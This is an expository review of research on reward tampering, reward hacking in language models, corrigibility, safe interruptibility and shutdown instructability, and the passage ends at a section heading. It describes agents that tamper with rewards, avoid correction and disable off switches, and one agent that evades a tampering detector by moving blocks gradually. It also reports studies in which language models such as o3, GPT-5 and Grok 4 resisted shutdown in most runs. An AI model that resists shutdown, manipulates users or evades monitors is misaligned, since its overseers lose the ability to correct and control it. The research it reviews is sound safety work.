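Everitt and colleagues call an agent that takes this into account "TI-considering", where TI stands for time inconsistency, a change in the agent's preferred plan over time. In the grid, the agent leaves the value tiles alone, avoids the user so that nobody corrects it, and delivers the rocks. This still counts as tampering because avoiding the user breaks one of the designers' conditions. The agent's intended reward is the lowest in the table.

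A "TI-ignoring" agent plans each step as if its current reward function will determine all its later actions, so it has no incentive to influence that function. It has no reason to go around the user, and it delivers the diamond after the correction. The idea comes from research on agents that people can safely interrupt. Its drawbacks are that the agent accepts accidental changes as readily as deliberate ones and can't prepare for foreseeable corrections.

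The argument also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must depend only on the state. For TI-considering agents, the argument further assumes that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works.

Two other designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. One is direct learning, the approach behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has no tampering path because the reward depends directly on the user's preferences. The agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about those preferences, so it still has an incentive to make that evidence more informative. In the grid, this leads it to visit the user as soon as possible, but in the real world it could also lead it to interrogate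 people by force. The designers must specify how the user's feedback relates to the user's intentions, because the agent can't learn this from experience. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual version applies the earlier redesign of the recommendation system to the reward function. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it under some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Its real actions can't influence that function. To predict the function, however, the agent must learn how users respond, and users must respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

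The paper's example of input tampering is a grid in which the agent sees only four tiles at a time. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fakes stay in the same place in its view as it moves. The reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, so a standard agent fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. The agent's action changes how its view relates to the world, which changes the view and therefore the reward.

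Making rewards depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations doesn't stop it from faking observations, but it can ensure that the agent gains nothing by doing so. In the grid, the designers could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, walks right and stops. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but someone who could write that function might as well program the policy directly.

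Bill Hibbard suggested rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. This removes the direct causal link from observation to reward. An agent that predicts its future observations has to keep track of the real diamond, because fake ones can be cleared away. It therefore gains nothing from the fakes. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes show progress on the task.

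The model that produces the beliefs is also a new target for tampering. The pair (0.9, 0.1) could mean 90% confidence in one state under today's model and in a different state after more training. A TI-considering agent may therefore have reason to preserve its current model, while a TI-ignoring agent doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues combine a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards, which under their assumptions removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent is. They prefer such designs to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. The designs don't help anyone write a good reward, so an agent could still exploit a flawed one. The paper gives pseudocode for the agents but no experiments.

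### REALab and decoupled approval

In November 2020 the same six DeepMind researchers released two papers that used trained neural networks to study reward tampering. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the reward. The agent can push or throw these blocks, whereas most simulators send the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. Moving one block corrupts the reward for a single step, while moving the other corrupts it permanently.

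In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a method that builds on the decoupled feedback of 2017. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, and the agent optimises only the rating for the current step. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The main task in the test was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then stand on a sensor, which opened a door to a large apple worth 10.

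Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update to a decoupled agent's policy is the same as it would be without corruption, assuming that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about. Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. An agent that asks about the action it takes reads 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that works half the time and tampers half the time gets the extra 10 half the time, whichever action it asks about. It therefore reads 6 on average for working and 5 for tampering, and it learns to work.

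| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained with decoupled approval tampered no more often than an agent with a secure reward, whose 6% tampering rate presumably came from accidental contact with the blocks. But most of the improvement came from optimising approval one step at a time. Without decoupling, the agent gathered apples as intended until its route took it next to a block, and then threw the block. The detector worked almost perfectly on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

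These results come from one task, and most are averages of two training runs. The supervisor was a network that had learned from the true rewards, which real tasks don't provide. Uesato and colleagues also say that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption. One example would be an agent persuading its supervisor to favour a particular action.

They also found a problem for the causal diagrams. Without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, their variant of Q-learning can converge on tampering, even with exactly the same feedback. The diagrams can't detect this because, like any analysis of this kind, they start from the agent's objective.

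### What carries over to language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, including on tasks where a model can run code. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. A coding model that writes a program to pass only the tests it can see is gaming, while one that edits the tests is tampering. The theory gives conditions under which tampering benefits an agent, and recent papers use it in different ways.

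*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) comes closest to the formal work, though it has its own model and proof. (Wireheading is an older word for an agent taking control of its reward signal.) Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ below 1. The tampering action always gives an observed reward of 1, while honest actions average at most *r*, which is below 1. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), while any plan that starts with an honest action is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ), which is less. With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, tampering forever is worth 10 and a plan that starts honestly is worth at most 9.8.

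The diagrams show only that an optimal agent may tamper, whereas this result shows that it will. However, the result follows almost directly from the assumption, which already makes tampering the highest-reward action in every state. Experiments are needed to determine how often a trained model finds and uses such an action.

*MONA* (2025) builds on the practical side of the 2020 work. Its method optimises each step separately and uses an overseer's approval to indicate how much an action helps later. It aims to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up, while accepting single-step hacking, which is easier to deal with. The approval agent in REALab had shown the same pattern, throwing the blocks when it was next to them but not planning a route to them.

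*The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the results from the diagrams as premises in an argument about human override. It mentions the designs that remove the incentive to tamper, but concludes that agents in general treat the people who set their goals as something to shape. The theorems show only that a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper, and that a TI-ignoring agent with a private, state-based reward function has none.

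Much of the newest work tries to detect reward hacking rather than remove its cause. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites methods for auditing rewards and for monitoring a model's internal activations as it writes. The REALab detector is a reason to test such methods on models trained against them.

### Who paid

Public money paid for part of the early theory. The 2017 paper acknowledges a grant from the Australian Research Council. It lists Everitt and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, and Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Several of the later designs also appeared, under other names, in Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis at the same university.

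By the 2021 revision of the main paper, Everitt and Hutter list both DeepMind and the university, while Krakovna and Ramana Kumar list only DeepMind. The two 2020 papers give DeepMind as the only affiliation for all six authors (Kumar, Krakovna, Everitt, Legg, Jonathan Uesato and Richard Ngo). Besides paying the researchers, DeepMind provided one of its internal simulators for REALab, and most of the agents trained for eight hours on Google's specialised chips.

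## Corrigibility: interruption, shutdown and human control

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, some agents walk around the user so that nobody can correct their reward function. An agent that did this in the real world would be hard to repair, whatever its original fault. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. The idea took its technical form outside the AI companies, in a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

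- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

To make this precise, they study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and look for a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button. It must have no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. Any agents it builds must also obey the button. Otherwise, it must pursue its ordinary goal.

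### Why a reward maximiser may disable its off switch

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility comes from its ordinary task unless the programmers press the button, in which case it gets a fixed payoff for shutting down.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The task is worth 10, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can disable the button, or it can behave so alarmingly that they press it nine times out of ten. Either option takes effort and cuts the value of the task to 9.

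| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown pays 0 | If it pays 10 | If it pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Disable the button | 0% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent disables the button in the first case because it can't finish the task after a shutdown, not because it fears death. Soares and colleagues prove the general version: if the payoff is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely. In the example, the agent works normally only if the payoff lies between 8 and 10.25. This range narrows as the manipulation takes less utility, until only a payoff of exactly 10 works.

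They therefore suggest setting the payoff equal to the most utility the agent could get without a press, so that the agent expects the same utility either way. This is the idea behind *utility indifference*. The entry *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online reference work, describes a more ambitious goal, in which the AI also wants the button to keep existing. Indifference alone doesn't achieve this, because an agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to repair it or to avoid building helpers that ignore it. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

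They also argue against simply adding penalties for deception, because an agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers has reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a design in which the incentive to deceive never arises.

### Safely interruptible agents

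The agent in that model already knows about the button, but a learning agent finds out about interruptions by experiencing them, which creates a different problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, outdoor work is worth 0.5 on average, so the interruptions unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

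Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford, propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. Their scheme has three parts:

- A trigger I(*h*), between 0 and 1, says whether to interrupt the agent after the history *h* of its actions and observations. It might respond to a signal from a remote control or to a nearby cliff edge.
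- An interruption policy π_INT takes over when the interruption starts. It might stop all motion.
- A cap θ limits the probability that the interruption takes effect. It changes over time and rises towards 1.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action *a* is

θ·I(*h*)·π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ·I(*h*))·π(*a* | *h*)

The cap is the chance that the agent obeys once a person has pressed the button, not how often the person presses it. The cap has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops in the same place can never learn what lies beyond that point.

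The definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies after the same history. Let the agent run with interruptions for *t* steps. Then let V*_t be the expected future reward of the best policy from that point on, and let V_t be that of the agent's own policy π, in both cases with no further interruptions. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of caps rising to 1 for which

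V*_t − V_t → 0 as *t* → ∞

with probability 1, in every environment of the class under study. This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average gap over time goes to 0. In both forms, the agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

This standard is hard to meet for an agent that plans around its interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that earns the most reward when interruptions are taken into account can fail to meet even the weak form.

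### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn a table of estimates. Each entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, discounted by γ per step. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry it has just used towards a target. If the step earned a reward *r*, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest entry for the next state)
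- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the entry for the action the agent actually takes in the next state)

The example in the proof amounts to two rooms, with a discount factor of γ = ½. In the first room, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second room, earning 1 for the move and 1 for every step there. Moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, while staying forever is worth 1.8. Suppose people interrupt the agent in the second room by forcing an action that earns 0.

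Q-learning's target for moving is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, because the best entry for the second room is still 2 whatever action the person forces. Sarsa's target depends on the forced action, which earns 0 now and at most ½ × 2 = 1 later. If interruptions almost always take effect, Sarsa's target for moving is about 1.5 at most. That is less than the 1.8 for staying, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. If the interruptions then stopped, staying would still earn it 0.2 less than moving.

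"Safe Sarsa" repairs Sarsa with a small change, calculating its target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong form. The proofs assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often while gradually exploring less. They also require that the cap on the probability of interruption not rise too fast. A cap of 1 − *c*/log *t* works for a constant *c* of at most 1, with exploration shrinking at a similar rate.

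"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves the weak form of safe interruptibility for a modified version of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption.

The theorems assume that the reward function is correct, and they leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe as easily. A scheduled shutdown, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, would need a different solution because the agent should prepare for it. Safe interruptibility also doesn't prevent the agent from breaking the button. If the shortest route to a reward runs over the button, an agent that doesn't take interruptions into account has no reason to avoid it.

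### The off-switch test of 2017

A year later DeepMind tested the prediction on neural networks. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments, each isolating one safety problem. In the off-switch environment, the agent walks through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the run ends at step 100. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour to step on a button.

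Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour adds four. A direct run scores 40 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −30 when the two are equally likely. A run that disables the mechanism always scores 36, so an agent that maximises reward takes the detour. Leike and colleagues also gave each environment a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. Here it counts only the runs without an interruption, so the direct route beats the detour by 40 to 36.

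Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of its own behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which they set up to learn as Q-learning does, did not. They reported a difference of only 4 points on their plots. These are old algorithms on a tiny grid, but the result matched the theory.

The match depended on which action Rainbow learned from. When the mechanism stopped the agent, it replaced the agent's chosen action, "left", with "up", which ran into a wall. Rainbow had to learn from the "up" it carried out, which required a small change to its code. If it had learned from the "left" it had chosen, it would have learned that moving left often leads nowhere, as if the interruption were part of the corridor.

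Langlois and Everitt studied the general question of what an agent learns when the action carried out can differ from the one its policy chose. Their 2021 paper was one of the first from the working group on causal incentives. Some algorithms produce agents that ignore changes to their actions completely, while others produce agents that try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. Developers' choice of learning algorithm can therefore influence how an agent responds to being overridden.

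### Shutdown instructability

Interruptibility concerns what an agent learns, not whether the person who can interrupt it knows when to do so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include that person in the definition. They model shutdown as a causal influence diagram in which the AI makes two decisions. After the first, a person makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". After the second, the AI either stops (S = 0) or continues. S = 0 also requires any agents it has created to stop. The outcome determines the person's utility U, where 0 is neutral.

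A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If we set the request to "shut down", the system always stops. The intervention extends this to situations in which the person would not normally have asked.
- Vigilance: the policy ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the system continue, given what the person knows, is lower than that of stopping it.
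- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the system down is at least 0.

The caution condition rules out a system that makes itself indispensable, so that stopping it would cause a disaster and even a vigilant person would never ask it to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. If stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0.

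The second result concerns people who change their minds. Suppose a chatbot is trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it, and each user is equally likely to value further conversation at +1 or −1, with stopping worth 0. A bot that never manipulates users and always obeys them will continue only with those who value further conversation, so the average value to users is ½. A bot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask, also averages ½ because the two reversals cancel out.

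Carey and Everitt call both bots *shutdown aligned*, because each stops whenever stopping is better for the user. But if the user now cares only about the bot doing as it is told, the second bot's average falls to −1, because it defies every request. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves the person vigilant. The theorem gives a precise reason to want an obedient system even when another system already produces good results.

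The definition is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions, but a designer would need to know that function to run it directly. As they note, a designer who knew it could simply build an agent that maximises it, and instructions would matter much less. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in that function. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers who debate a plan's merits to keep the person informed, and penalties for irreversible effects to encourage caution. None of these guarantees vigilance with probability 1, which the theorem requires.

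Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Turning off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents.

### Four properties of one chatbot

Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) classes interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility, and writers often conflate the related terms. The differences are easier to see in the example of a chatbot that can start helper bots and has a stop button that sometimes breaks.

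| Property | What it requires of the chatbot | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Repeated forced stops don't change how it ends up learning to converse | It leaves the stop button broken |
| Utility indifference | Its expected utility is the same whether or not the user asks it to stop | It starts helper bots that ignore the request |
| Corrigibility | It accepts the stop, doesn't manipulate the user, repairs or reports the button, and starts only helpers that also stop | Nothing on this list, but no known utility function guaranteed it all in 2015 |
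| Shutdown instructability | It and its helpers stop on request, the user asks whenever stopping is better, and stopping does no harm on average | It manipulates the user about other matters, if the benefits outweigh the harm |

The 2015 criteria depend partly on what the agent attempts, while instructability depends on what happens. This makes instructability easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the chatbot. It also means the result depends on the user, so the same chatbot could pass with an attentive user and fail with a distracted one.

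Carey and Everitt use their definition to compare earlier designs. Utility indifference makes the agent plan as if no shutdown request will come, so it may not preserve its ability to obey one. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the agent plan for outcomes both with and without a request, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. This gives it a reason to avoid helpers that won't stop, but no reason to keep the user properly informed. Under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can ignore instructions if its initial beliefs about the user's values are wrong or if the user makes mistakes.

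### The case against a single reward

In July 2025 Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University offered an explanation for these failures and a new design. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment with these features:

- a shutdown action after which the reward is 0 forever;
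- a tampering action that fixes all later rewards at a constant more than twice the highest normal one;
- catastrophic states that people consider bad but that still earn a positive reward.

The result follows largely from the premises. Suppose that normal rewards are at most 1, tampering fixes them at 2.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Normal work is then worth at most 10 in total, and shutdown is worth 0. Even if the tampering step itself earns nothing, the rewards that follow are worth 0.9 × 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 18.9. The agent therefore tampers, and afterwards it has no reason to shut down when asked. The theorem fixes the payoff for shutdown at 0, which rules out the 2015 remedy of adding a compensating payoff.

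Nayebi's alternative scores the agent on five separate measures, in order of priority:

1. It waits for the person's decision.
2. It keeps the off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
5. It does the task.

Each score has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. For example, with task scores between −1 and 1, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 can meet the paper's conditions. Acting without waiting changes the first score from +1 to −1, which subtracts 20 from the weighted total. The agent could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from truthfulness, caution and the task, so it waits.

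The impossibility result shows that a reward fails if it gives the agent nothing for remaining correctable and a great deal for tampering. It doesn't show that a single number can't make an agent corrigible, because the total is still a single number.

For a single step, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every condition except the one about creating other agents, which doesn't apply. Another theorem covers many steps and agents that create copies of themselves. If the five scores are learned imperfectly, the chance of failure is at most a constant times their total error. With the weights above and a smallest possible penalty of 0.5 for irreversible effects, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of 0.05 means the chance of failure is at most 16%.

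The design also faces an earlier objection from Soares and colleagues, that an agent with a reason to mislead people will search for deceptions its penalty fails to cover. Large weights prevent the agent from trading honesty for task reward, but they don't help if the measure of honesty has gaps. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is learning accurate scores from enough data. Nayebi also criticises the earlier causal work for assuming access to the person's utility, yet the proof that the new agent benefits people still assumes the vigilance and caution conditions and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem.

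### How hard is the shutdown problem?

These designs all assume that capable agents would otherwise tend to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad questions how much the arguments for this assumption establish. The paper narrows the problem to agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such an agent should shut down on request, should not try to prevent the request, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent must not cause its own shutdown, since an agent on the verge of a catastrophe perhaps should shut itself down.

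One of the theorems under examination, by Elliott Thornley, shows that under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably act to prevent a press. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is itself information. A dog may want to eat something off the pavement and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that hears an urgent request should raise its estimate of the harm it might do by continuing, and may then prefer to stop. This reply works only if the agent cares about that harm or about what people want. Thorstad says defenders of the theorem have to argue that it wouldn't care, while people who worry about shutdown think nobody can guarantee that it would.

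The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Janos Kramar, is about how an agent behaves in states it never met in training. It assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the right behaviour on the training states. Suppose that under one of these functions the agent prefers shutdown in a new state. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function under which it prefers to stay on, provided it cares enough about the distant future. So the chance that the agent prefers shutdown is at most about one half, and it falls as the number of states the agent can keep returning to grows.

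Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it alone. This objection is strong, since trained networks do generalise to some extent. But it doesn't show that they generalise correctly about shutdown, and that has to be tested.

Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad takes this as evidence that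 the resistance came more from unclear instructions than from a drive to survive. No catastrophe was at stake in the task, so the results provide little evidence about the narrower problem.

Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown, but the training also reduces what the agents achieve. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent extends the run and collects 100. The neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, and the loss grows with the value of the long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. Whether the training is worth the loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, which Thorstad leaves open. Developers also have reasons to want a working off switch when the risk is far less than an existential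 catastrophe, and for them the broader 2015 problem remains.

### Who paid

MIRI supported the 2015 paper. Three of its four authors worked there, and the fourth, Armstrong, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

DeepMind's contribution to *Safely Interruptible Agents* was Orseau's time. His co-author Armstrong lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as his affiliations. The institute announced the paper as a collaboration with DeepMind and identified Armstrong as Alexander Tamas Fellow (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). The paper also thanks Tamas. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes Armstrong as a research associate.

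The gridworlds paper has eight authors, all affiliated with DeepMind, though Tom Everitt also lists the Australian National University. DeepMind therefore paid for most of the work, although people at MIRI helped develop one of the environments. The 2021 paper on modified actions came from the causal incentives working group and had its usual mix of funding. *Human Control* lists Ryan Carey at Oxford and Everitt at DeepMind, and its acknowledgements name no funder.

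## Agency and world models: what a capable agent must have learned

A causal influence diagram marks some nodes as an agent's decisions and others as its goals. In the work on incentives and corrigibility, researchers labeled the nodes using their own knowledge of the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for an experiment that would show which nodes are decisions and which are goals. Later papers from the same company examined what an agent must have learned about its environment to do well there, and proved that an observer could recover that knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

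### A system that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent on this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

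In 2018, Orseau and others defined an agent as a system whose behaviour can be described more briefly by referring to an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. The definition also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because that behaviour is already too short to compress.

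Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with probability 30%. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this over many trials, it will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four.

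The causal graph for one trial is choice → position → cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second node for each variable's mechanism, the rule that sets it. The mechanisms here are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. The policy responds to changes in the other two, so arrows run to it from both. Changing a mechanism differs from an ordinary intervention, such as lifting the mouse onto the left square in a single trial, because the mouse can learn about the change.

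### Finding agents by experiment

The procedure has three steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. Test each arrow between mechanisms. It is "terminal" if the response continues after the experimenters cut the first variable off from everything it affects, and stops after they cut off the responding variable in the same way.
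3. Mark a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no outgoing arrows to cut, and the mouse would stop adapting to the distribution only if its choice no longer affected where it went. The arrow from iciness to the policy is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese. The procedure therefore finds an agent that chooses a direction, wants cheese, and cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

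Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram if every agent responds optimally to every change and breaks ties consistently, and if the experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. These are strong assumptions. Under weaker ones, the procedure still finds the decisions but may mislabel some nodes. The experiments are easy to run in a software simulation but mostly impossible to run on a firm.

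Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a changed environment, but that the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally isn't.

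This agrees with the worry that the utility node in a diagram describes the training process and not the trained network. In Kenton and colleagues' view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This leaves open how to classify a deployed language model. They classify humans as agents partly because we can tell a human that the heater now cools. By the same reasoning, a frozen model that changes its plan when a user tells it about this change should count as an agent on its own.

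### What adapting well requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study what a system must know to adapt well. Their conference slides describe a medical assistant trained on records of people who take painkillers when they feel ill. A new user takes painkillers every day because a doctor prescribed them for recurring headaches. An assistant that has learned only that taking painkillers is associated with illness may misjudge this user, while one that knows what causes people to take them can account for the prescription.

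The theorem treats such changes as interventions. A *local intervention* changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with set probabilities. The premises are:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the other things its utility depends on. Diagnosing a disease qualifies, but steering a robot doesn't.
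- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. After any mixture of local interventions, its regret (the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy) is at most δ.

The agent's policies therefore determine the causal graph, and the probabilities on it, for all the variables that affect the utility. The result is exact if δ is 0. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. The result holds for "almost all" environments, because in a few the probabilities are so finely balanced that they hide a variable's influence. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but never its average.

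The proof treats the agent as an oracle and looks for mixtures of interventions at which its decision flips. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that keeping people awake for a week gives them a fever with probability 0.8, a figure we don't know. A diagnostic system scores a point for each correct answer to "does this person have a fever?" and knows only the experimenters' procedure. They keep each person awake with probability *q* and otherwise make sure that the person has no fever. The chance of a fever is 0.8*q*, so a good system switches its answer to "yes" when 0.8*q* passes ½, at *q* = 0.625. From the switching point we can calculate the unknown probability, ½ ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. If fever caused sleeplessness instead, keeping people awake would not affect the fever rate, and the system would give the same answer whether the experimenters kept people awake or made them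 sleep. The switching points therefore also reveal the direction of causation.

A causal model was already known to be enough to find good policies after any such change. Together, the two results imply that learning to adapt is equivalent to learning the causal model. The premise is therefore very demanding, because an agent that decides well after every intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, must know a great deal. Richens and Everitt expect that only part of the causal graph could be recovered from an agent robust to fewer changes.

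Their result makes an old idea more precise. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is famous as a proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. But as John Wentworth pointed out in 2021, the theorem's "model" can be trivial, such as a controller that does the same thing in every state.

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes most of what people mean by an agent. Richens and Everitt said that this restriction mainly simplified the proofs and that they expected to remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title indicates that it extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

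### Many goals in one environment

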